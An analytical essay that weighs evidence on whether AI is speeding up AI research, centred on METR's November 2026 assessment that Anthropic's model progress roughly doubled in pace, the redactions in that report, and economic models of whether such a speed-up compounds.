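METR's time horizon is based on tasks closer to AI research than those in most benchmarks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is measured. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the agent usually finishes much sooner.

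METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but models released since 2024 fit a doubling time of three to four months. This is largely the same acceleration that Epoch AI found, since the time horizon was one of its four measures.

METR's tasks are now too easy to show whether growth sped up again in 2026. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives time horizons of 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. That is two doublings in six months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limit. If the true figure were 5 hours, the doubling time would be about eight months, and if it were 66, about six weeks. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in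 May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure.

Results on cybersecurity tasks suggest a further speed-up. In November 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend. Anthropic catching up can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two models is OpenAI's. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new trend.

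In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's tasks are too tidy to represent real work, and cites OpenAI's data on jobs its staff gave to agents. Between June and October 2026, the length of job that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of how much research a model can take over. Progress may still have accelerated, because growth can be slower than a steep forecast but faster than before.

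### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI is making research faster, research results should arrive faster too. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR gathered public records of discoveries in three fields and looked for a change in slope around January.

The sharpest rise was in disclosed software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI demonstrably found 18 of those 39. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit grew much more slowly, so important discoveries probably rose less than total disclosures.

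In mathematics, the evidence was suggestive but harder to interpret. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. On well-known lists of open problems, AI had contributed to three solutions in 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

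METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area that matters most for self-improvement. It followed seven long-running efforts, including the chess program Stockfish and the search for faster ways to multiply matrices. The effort most like a frontier lab's work is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. AI had made five credited contributions to the speedrun, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement. Progress had been regular since September 2025 after a slow period, but METR couldn't tell whether uncredited AI help was the reason.

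This is some evidence against the claim that AI is already transforming AI research, since a training contest with a clear score should suit today's agents. But companies have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities and much less on winning speedruns, which may explain part of the difference. Outsiders may also have weaker tools. For example, Anthropic limits how much Claude Fable 5 will help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models. A lab that finds a better training algorithm also has good reason to keep it secret, whereas many vulnerabilities become public once someone fixes them.

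### Unreleased models

According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast concerns an internal model newer than the one behind Fable 5.2. METR also tested an early version of Fable 5.2's underlying model, and even that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Public scores therefore set a minimum for the capability of a lab's internal models, but the gap between public and internal capability can change without outsiders noticing. If a lab delays releasing a model by three months, its progress will seem to slow down and then speed up, even if the pace of its research never changed.

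The effects of AI help also reach the public late. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview by March 2026. If it made them faster, the improvement would appear only in models they developed afterward, which might well be the autumn releases. The timing is consistent with AI help, but equally consistent with the labs having trained larger models on new chips that year.

Released models' scores are more useful for ruling out claims of a large speed-up. If the pace at the frontier had doubled in November 2025 and the gains had reached the public promptly, the best model a year later would have been about 14 points above the earlier trend line. It was 6 points above, which is consistent with a pace 1.4 times as fast over that year. A bigger speed-up is possible only if it started later or if much of the gain is still in models the labs haven't released. Checking that requires scores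 for the internal models and the dates when staff began to use them.

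## METR's investigation inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records, including scores for models that Anthropic has never released. They wanted to know whether progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

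Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the difference. A few disagreed, and all of them were quite uncertain.

METR regards a clear acceleration at a lab as surprising, given diminishing returns and how much progress depends on computing power. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes it a little less likely that METR's expectations biased its finding.

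### What METR could see

The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide but predefined range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic also supplied most of the data METR asked for, and thezvi quotes METR's list of it. The right-hand column below gives the question that each kind of data helps answer.

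| Data | Question |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks | How fast are the models improving? |
| Computing power used for training, by type of training | Do larger training runs explain the change? |
| Past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, data and chips | Is research producing more than it used to? |
| Headcount, and which staff were behind which progress | Does hiring explain the change? |
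| Staff surveys, code counts and spending on agents | How much do staff rely on AI? |
| Internal documents on autonomous research | Does AI contribute anything important alone? |

Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably prevented mistakes, but METR therefore learned how to interpret the data partly from the company it was assessing.

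Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. The scores for those models are therefore Anthropic's own.

METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. The check might have tested figures like the 12% share for safety work that Anthropic published in September.

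Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors might welcome a report of rapid progress. But the same finding brought the company close to a warning threshold in its safety policy, so it also had reasons to want a lower number.

The most important condition was that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

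### How METR measured the change in pace

The measurement that readers can follow uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a score and a date. One trend line runs through the models from before October 2025 and another through the models since then. The slope of each line is the number of points gained per year, and dividing the second slope by the first gives the acceleration:

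acceleration = points per year since October 2025 / points per year before October 2025

METR estimated this ratio at 1.9. In April, Anthropic fitted its own trend lines and put the earlier slope at about 15.5 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 means about 29 points a year. That means Anthropic's models gained roughly as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

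Unlike the public trends, METR's data included unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three were recent models, which METR knew by the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022.

METR dated the unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it, since it had no release date. The comparison works best when every model has the same kind of date. Suppose a company releases two models a year apart, and the second scores 20 points higher. If an analyst dates the first by its release and the second by internal use two months before its release, the gain seems to take only ten months, which works out to 24 points a year instead of 20.

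After Claude Mythos Preview, it was unclear whether Anthropic's progress had jumped once or had become faster, and the new models help answer that. METR's ratio is almost the same as the 1.86 that Anthropic calculated in April, but it is based on several more models, which METR judged made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. thezvi goes further, arguing that the public models are still consistent with a single step up at Mythos but that the internal models rule this out. Three models in four months are the right kind of evidence, but they are not enough to rule it out.

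The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which would be about 23 to 43 points a year on the same baseline. The real uncertainty is larger. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

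The index converts benchmark scores into capability using an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the top, so a model needs more than twice as much extra capability to go from 95% to 98% as to go from 50% to 60%. The true gain is larger than the curve implies if the last few tasks in a benchmark are far harder than the rest, and smaller if they are only slightly harder. The assumed shape of the curve matters so much because the newest models, which determine the recent slope, score near the top of many benchmarks.

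| Estimate | Acceleration | What it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x | AECI scores of Anthropic's models |
| Confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x | Error in the scores |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x | Different assumptions behind the index |
| All developers' models included | 1.4x | A wider set of models |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x | Benchmarks, interviews and redacted evidence |

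METR gave an informal range for its overall judgment, saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is not a second confidence interval. A ratio of 1.1 would hardly count as an acceleration, so the index alone can't establish a doubling. METR's belief in a doubling must rest partly on evidence it could not publish.

### A slow start, and tasks that are easy to grade

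METR sees reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low, and gives some weight to this as an explanation for the high acceleration ratio. At today's pace of 29 points a year, a baseline of 15.5 gives an acceleration of 1.9x, while a baseline of 20 would give about 1.5x.

The lower figure of 1.4x, from the analysis that includes all developers' models, may reflect this problem. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4x and 1.9x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would overstate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make an analysis that combines their models misleading. The public record doesn't clearly support one explanation over the other. It shows the frontier as a whole advancing about 1.4 times as fast over the past year, which gives readers who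 distrust Anthropic's index a second reason to prefer the lower figure.

The other doubt about the index is about which tasks it covers. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR may be overstating the acceleration if it does not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. If half of what makes a model useful were messy work, and progress on that half had kept its old pace, doubling the pace on the other half would make overall progress only 1.5x as fast.

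METR could also be wrong in the other direction. Some of the growth rates it examined had recently risen again. AECI scores have also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, which is the opposite of what benchmark critics usually expect.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The slopes show that something changed after October 2025, but not why. METR first considered the usual explanation for better models, more computing power, and said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

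Anthropic's training runs certainly grew after October 2025, but they had been growing before then too. If each tripling of training compute adds the same number of points to a model's score, and compute tripled in both the year before October 2025 and the year after, then compute explains none of the difference between the two years. Under that assumption, compute could make the slope steeper only if it grew faster than before, and METR had Anthropic's confidential compute figures to check for this. This part of the attribution depends least on judgment, because a lab has exact records of the chips it uses. The compute check also makes it harder to attribute the whole year's faster progress to the size of Mythos Preview, even if size did cause much of that model's jump.

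Even when training compute doesn't explain an acceleration, a lab may have hired more researchers, given them more chips for experiments, or had a run of good ideas. METR thinks such causes probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is consistent with this, since the company credited the gains it could identify to human research. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

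METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's share of the acceleration had risen to perhaps 80% by October 2026. It could not observe Anthropic without AI, so it had to weigh competing explanations. It ruled out training compute. Staff were using agents far more than a year earlier, and their interview and survey responses were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Some of the other evidence METR used for this step is redacted. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

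Brinsa also reports one researcher's account that suggests how AI might have this effect. Testing an idea used to take a day or two of preparation, so staff skipped some experiments. Now that AI does much of that work, they try far more ideas. Faster coding could plausibly speed up progress this way, because staff can run experiments they would otherwise have skipped.

If the pace has doubled and 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, then on the simplest reading AI makes Anthropic about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. With the old pace at 1 and the new pace at 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the added 1. Without AI, Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2, and 2 / 1.2 is about 1.67. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of METR's range and for a case in which AI caused only half of the acceleration.

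| Overall acceleration | Speed-up from AI if it caused 50% | Speed-up from AI if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.13x | 1.23x |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| 3x | 1.5x | 2.14x |

These are the right figures to compare with Ryan Greenblatt's forecast that AI would speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR's central estimate of 1.67x is well above that. But his forecast was nearly right if the overall acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, or if AI caused only half of a doubling. METR's report is therefore some evidence that his forecast was too low, but not strong evidence.

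The result also fits better with what staff say about their own work. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.67x speed-up requires staff to work about 3.5 times as fast with AI, slightly less than the 4x Anthropic's researchers reported in March.

### The polls that said twelve times

By October, staff were reporting much more than 4x. In Anthropic's informal Slack polls, which people answered by clicking an emoji, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

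METR gave the polls very little weight, and the timing of the polls is another reason not to use the 12x figure to explain the past year. The most capable model in October was presumably one of those that had finished training since August, so staff had used it for a few weeks at most. Any help it gave will show up in models that Anthropic has yet to finish. Model 4 is mostly a result of the past year's research, and the models that could have sped up that research are older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The Indian Express is therefore misleading when it treats the unreleased models as the cause of the acceleration.

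The increase from the earlier poll is slightly more informative than the level. If Anthropic asked similar people a similar question both times, a habit of exaggerating would have inflated both answers, so the doubling would still be some evidence of a real increase. But people are often most enthusiastic about a model when it is new, and two emoji polls are weak evidence. Taken literally, 12x would make overall progress about three times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, which is the top of METR's range.

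### Mostly assistance

Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI working fully autonomously cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

METR's finding is consistent with Anthropic's earlier automation index, which showed no work at its autonomous level in August, but METR also assessed the importance of the models' work. An index that counts tasks could show some autonomous work as soon as a model began handling routine chores alone. METR looked for contributions that matter to the quality of the next model and did not find large ones. It relied on interviews and internal documents, as it did not set the unreleased models any research tasks of its own.

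If METR is right about the pace, AI can greatly speed up a lab's progress while people still choose the experiments and make the important decisions. Evidence that people remain in charge at OpenAI or Google DeepMind therefore wouldn't rule out that AI has sped up their progress.

METR did not publish separate figures for each stage of training, so the public estimate doesn't show whether AI sped up reinforcement learning a great deal and pretraining hardly at all, or the reverse.

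### The redactions

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful to outsiders, who might then see directly whether Anthropic's research is producing more than it used to, instead of inferring it from benchmark scores.

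METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, so Anthropic did not change the verdict. But readers are less able to check that verdict, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal, given the importance of the questions.

thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. METR's description of the hidden evidence is less encouraging. Much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations," and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. So the evidence influenced METR's conclusions, but a different team with the same documents might have come to somewhat different ones.

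METR also has an interest in staying on good terms with the labs, and notes that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. It did criticize these redactions in the opening paragraphs of its report.

On the day the report came out, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," which would worsen the dangers that METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still assessing the pros and cons.

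The second reason is serious. If Anthropic has found a way of using agents that makes research much faster, every competitor would like to know it. Even a number can help, since a rival that learned most of the gain came from one stage of training would know where to put its own staff. But this is a weaker reason to redact evidence of how large the speed-up is than evidence of how Anthropic achieved it, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was of each kind.

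Both reasons count against publication but not against adding reviewers. A second independent team could examine the same data under the same conditions and report only whether it agreed with METR. thezvi would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the full report. McCandlish himself wrote that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture.

Anthropic invited METR in, so it was not a randomly chosen lab. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. A company that expects this and invites someone to measure it may well differ from its competitors. METR's numbers don't directly measure OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and applying them there requires separate evidence that those labs use AI in the same way and with the same success.

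### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's own estimates over the preceding months give another way to judge METR's. In April 2026, when it introduced Mythos Preview, the company thought that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed so far. By August it believed it was close to a doubling. Yet the gains that staff report have only about tripled since March, from 4x to 12x, and the later figure comes from the weaker poll. Either the April reasoning was badly wrong, or much of the acceleration had causes other than AI.

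The August estimate appeared in a risk report, in which Anthropic reviews the dangers of its models. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version, where Anthropic was less sure, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall speed-up above 2 was plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one leading indicator in the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

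METR's complaint is fair. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If the error is anything like METR's own interval of 1.5 to 2.8, an estimate of 1.97 means the true figure is about equally likely to be above or below 2. Anthropic's wording was consistent with its central estimate, but it gave the public a definite answer to a question on which the company was undecided.

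Anthropic published two later estimates in system cards, the technical documents that a lab publishes with its models. It put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in the Claude Opus 5.5 card, about six weeks before METR's report, according to thezvi. It reported about 1.7x in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card. According to Infobae, METR's 1.9x is higher because METR included data from newer models that Anthropic has not released.

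| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Less than 2x |
| August risk report, private version | Just below 2x, possibly more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7x |
| METR, November | 1.9x on the AECI, about 2x overall |

Several estimates, based on different data and wording, put the acceleration between about 1.5x and 2x, but they are not independent because they all use Anthropic's data. The last three rows don't show that the pace climbed from 1.5x to 1.9x within weeks, since the first of them is a minimum and the private estimate from August was already as high as METR's. The August report was also about how much AI was speeding up research, whereas METR's 1.9x compares two slopes regardless of the cause.

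The exact figure matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning. On the same day as its main report, METR published a companion piece on the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

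Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing her colleagues' investigation, went further. She wrote that, based on her reading of their report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seems to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration." Her view fits METR's central estimate of about 2x but not the lower part of its range, since 1.3x would be well short of a doubling. McCandlish did not say in his post whether Anthropic agrees, but he promised that the company's own report on the speed of its progress would cover where it stands against the policy and new steps to strengthen its safety and security practices.

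## Whether a speed-up feeds on itself

A speed-up feeds on itself only if each new model makes the lab faster again. Crossing the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy would show that the company is moving twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't show that the company will keep getting faster. A lab could double its pace once because it gained a very good tool, then stay at that pace.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the speed-up compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

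### A worked example

Suppose a lab needs six months to make a new generation of model, and each new model cuts the time for the next by 20%. The intervals are then 6 months, 4.8, 3.84 and so on, and any number of generations would fit within 30 months. No real lab could keep this up, because a training run always takes some minimum time, so steady compounding is a strong assumption.

Now suppose that each generation also needs 25% more research effort than the one before. Cutting the time by 20% means working 1.25 times as fast, which is just enough to offset the extra work. The interval between generations therefore stays at six months, even though the models help more every time.

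In symbols:

next interval = current interval × d / s

Here s is the factor by which a new model speeds up research, and d is the factor by which the research needed for the next generation grows. The intervals shrink if s is greater than d. If both stay constant, all generations together take:

total time = first interval / (1 − d/s)

With s at 1.25 and d at 1, that is 6 / (1 − 0.8), or 30 months. In a one-off speed-up, s is above 1 for one generation and then returns to 1.

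The table gives the intervals in months for four cases. In the third case, two months of every cycle are spent on work that no model can shorten, such as the final training run, and only the remaining time shrinks by 20%.

| Interval | One-off speed-up | Compounding | Compounding, two months fixed | Compounding canceled by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6 |
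| 3rd | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 4th | 4.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 6 |
| 5th | 4.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Total | 25.2 | 20.2 | 23.4 | 30 |

### The economics of the loop

Nine researchers, most of them economists, have tried to work out whether the gains from using AI to improve AI are large enough to compound. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the term RSI because people use it inconsistently. They ask instead when AI progress would show a "self-sustaining acceleration," meaning that it keeps speeding up even if the lab adds no staff, chips or other outside inputs.

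In the economists' basic model, a lab finds a better algorithm, so the same training run produces a more capable AI model. That AI model makes the lab's research more productive, and the lab finds its next improvement sooner. But each discovery may make later ones harder. The economists measure an algorithm's efficiency by how little computing power a lab needs to reach a given capability. By one measure, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

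Three quantities decide the outcome, and the acceleration sustains itself if their product is greater than 1:

r × u × c > 1

| Quantity | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| r, the return to research | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by growth rate of research effort | 1, because each roughly triples in a year |
| u, the gain in research | Proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the ECI | Very little evidence |
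| c, the gain in capability | ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold | 6.5 |

Research effort combines researchers, the chips that run experiments and the chips that run AI agents. If r is 1 and c is 6.5, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

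To see how close the labs are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers had meanwhile become four times as productive, as Anthropic's March poll suggested, their productivity would have risen about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

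With a gain of 9%, the product is a little under 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to about 0.6% more, which would lead to about 0.3% more, and so on, for a total between 2% and 2.5%. The loop would more than double the effect of each discovery, but it would not keep the acceleration going by itself.

The 9% figure is probably too high, because the poll asked only about people's output. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labor makes research about 2.1 times as fast, which works out to about 5% per point. The comparison is also rough, because the poll concerned Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

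The 12x that staff reported in October doesn't clearly change the result, because the models had also improved a lot. Fable 5.2 scores about 13 points higher than the estimate for Mythos Preview, and the internal model that staff were rating was presumably at least as good. A tripling over 13 points works out to about 9% per point again.

The threshold is uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 2024 estimate that covers pretraining. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency across all of model development grows tenfold a year. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough but a 5% gain would not. However, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is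 growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call these estimates "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper adds that the gain from each point has probably been rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The estimates are better evidence about the first half of 2026 than about what comes next.

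The condition also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider this effect obvious for a single company, but they expect the wider economic loops to be slower. A lab could keep accelerating for years by buying more chips, even if the research loop alone were too weak to sustain the acceleration.

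### Fast progress and compounding progress

A lab can move fast without compounding, and compound without yet moving fast. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows this with a number like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects:

R = χ × a / σ

The gain a is how much a more capable model could raise research productivity. The fraction χ is how much of that gain survives testing, review and integration into the next model. The last term, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if R is below 1, the effect dies away.

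In the simplest version of this model, R doesn't depend on the lab's overall speed. With more staff and chips, a lab makes gains faster but also reaches harder problems sooner, so a rich lab can improve its models very quickly even if R is below 1. Progress at a lab with R slightly above 1 may look ordinary for a long time.

The length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains compound, because an improvement has to go into a new model before it can help produce the next one. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, an initial gain grows by at most 20% per cycle and takes almost two years to double, however fast the research goes.

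Burtsev also finds that improvements can compound across an industry even when they don't compound within any single lab. If one lab's improvement spreads to a second lab, whose work then helps the first, R for the group can rise above 1. This effect might not show up in data from Anthropic alone.

### What could slow the loop down

An untested idea is of little use to a lab, and testing it takes chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, with experiments using most of the rest. If labor can't replace chips, better AI researchers will mostly add to the experiments waiting to be run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether it can, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In a later paper with Cunningham,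 they call the findings inconclusive.

More chips for experiments may already explain part of Anthropic's speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Allowing for this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. Tadepalli infers the increase in chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from a count of its chips. But METR ruled out only training compute as the cause, so more compute for experiments could still have contributed. If Tadepalli is right, each further speed-up needs more hardware, and the lab's supply of it limits how fast the loop can run.

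The size of training runs could also limit a speed-up. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pretraining algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A lab that found better algorithms without adding chips might therefore gain less than past trends suggest. Cunningham and colleagues reply that labs may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were building large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, labs might look for different algorithms.

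Data could limit a self-reinforcing speed-up or help sustain it. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering web text seems to give a one-time boost, but if models learn to build good practice environments, data becomes part of the feedback loop.

Anthropic has already run into the limits of human review. The company expects gains to compound even if Claude never develops good research judgment, because each person will steer more and more of the work (Anthropic). Gains can compound this way only for a while. If people must keep doing 5% of the original work themselves, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 20 times, and the intervals stop shrinking as the lab approaches the cap.

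The oldest objection is that ideas get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. AI agents may run into this problem sooner than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, but only the low-hanging ones. If so, each new model would bring a burst of easy gains before progress slowed again.

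Results from the nanoGPT speedrun fit this pattern. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labor. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their returns fell much faster than people's. METR spent more than $10,000 on the agents and estimated that they kept up with people only until spending reached somewhere between $0 and $3,000. The runs were preliminary, and labs have released stronger models since July. Repeating the runs with those models would show whether each generation finds harder improvements or only finds the easy ones faster.

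Some kinds of improvement also have a fixed limit. A kernel that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If models mainly help with that kind of work, the lab gets what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt," and progress then depends on the parts that AI helps less.

### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR had a much better view of these limits at Anthropic than outside economists have. In November, METR reported that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considered algorithmic progress, computing power for training and experiments, and data.

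METR also wrote that "we are not confident in our current assessment." The Indian Express reports that METR's understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Those changes came within 11 weeks, so the assessment could well change again.

The finding is also narrower than some readers have assumed. A lab could improve its models at twice the old pace for a year without hitting a bottleneck, and still never get any faster than that. METR also concludes, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that there is a "significant risk" of even faster acceleration. That warning is reasonable, but it is based on METR not finding a bottleneck rather than on a measurement of a feedback loop. The four limits in METR's published finding do not include human review.

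Anthropic doesn't dispute the warning. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that METR thinks the pace could "by default, accelerate further" (ETV Bharat).

### Telling compounding from a single step up

In the table of intervals, the first two intervals are the same for a one-off speed-up and full compounding. An observer therefore needs at least four models to tell them apart, and even then the difference is only one month. Labs can easily delay or advance a release by that much. By the fifth interval the difference is more than two months, and the sixth model arrives five months earlier if the gains compound, so about six generations is a more realistic minimum.

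A model should count as a new generation only if staff used the previous model for most of the research that produced it. By that test, the three internal models in METR's data are closer to one generation than to three, because the first was finished too late to contribute much to the third.

One could instead time equal steps in capability. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models took about 7.7 months to gain 10 points on the company's version of the index. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, 10 points take about 4.1 months, so the models have gained nearly 30 points in the past year. Three 10-point steps of 4.1 months each would fit that record, but so would steps of 5.1, 4.1 and 3.3 months, each 20% shorter than the last. With so few models in METR's data, it is hard to tell a steady pace from an accelerating one.

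The next 30 points should be much more informative. They would take just over a year at a constant pace, but only about six months if each step kept shrinking by 20%.

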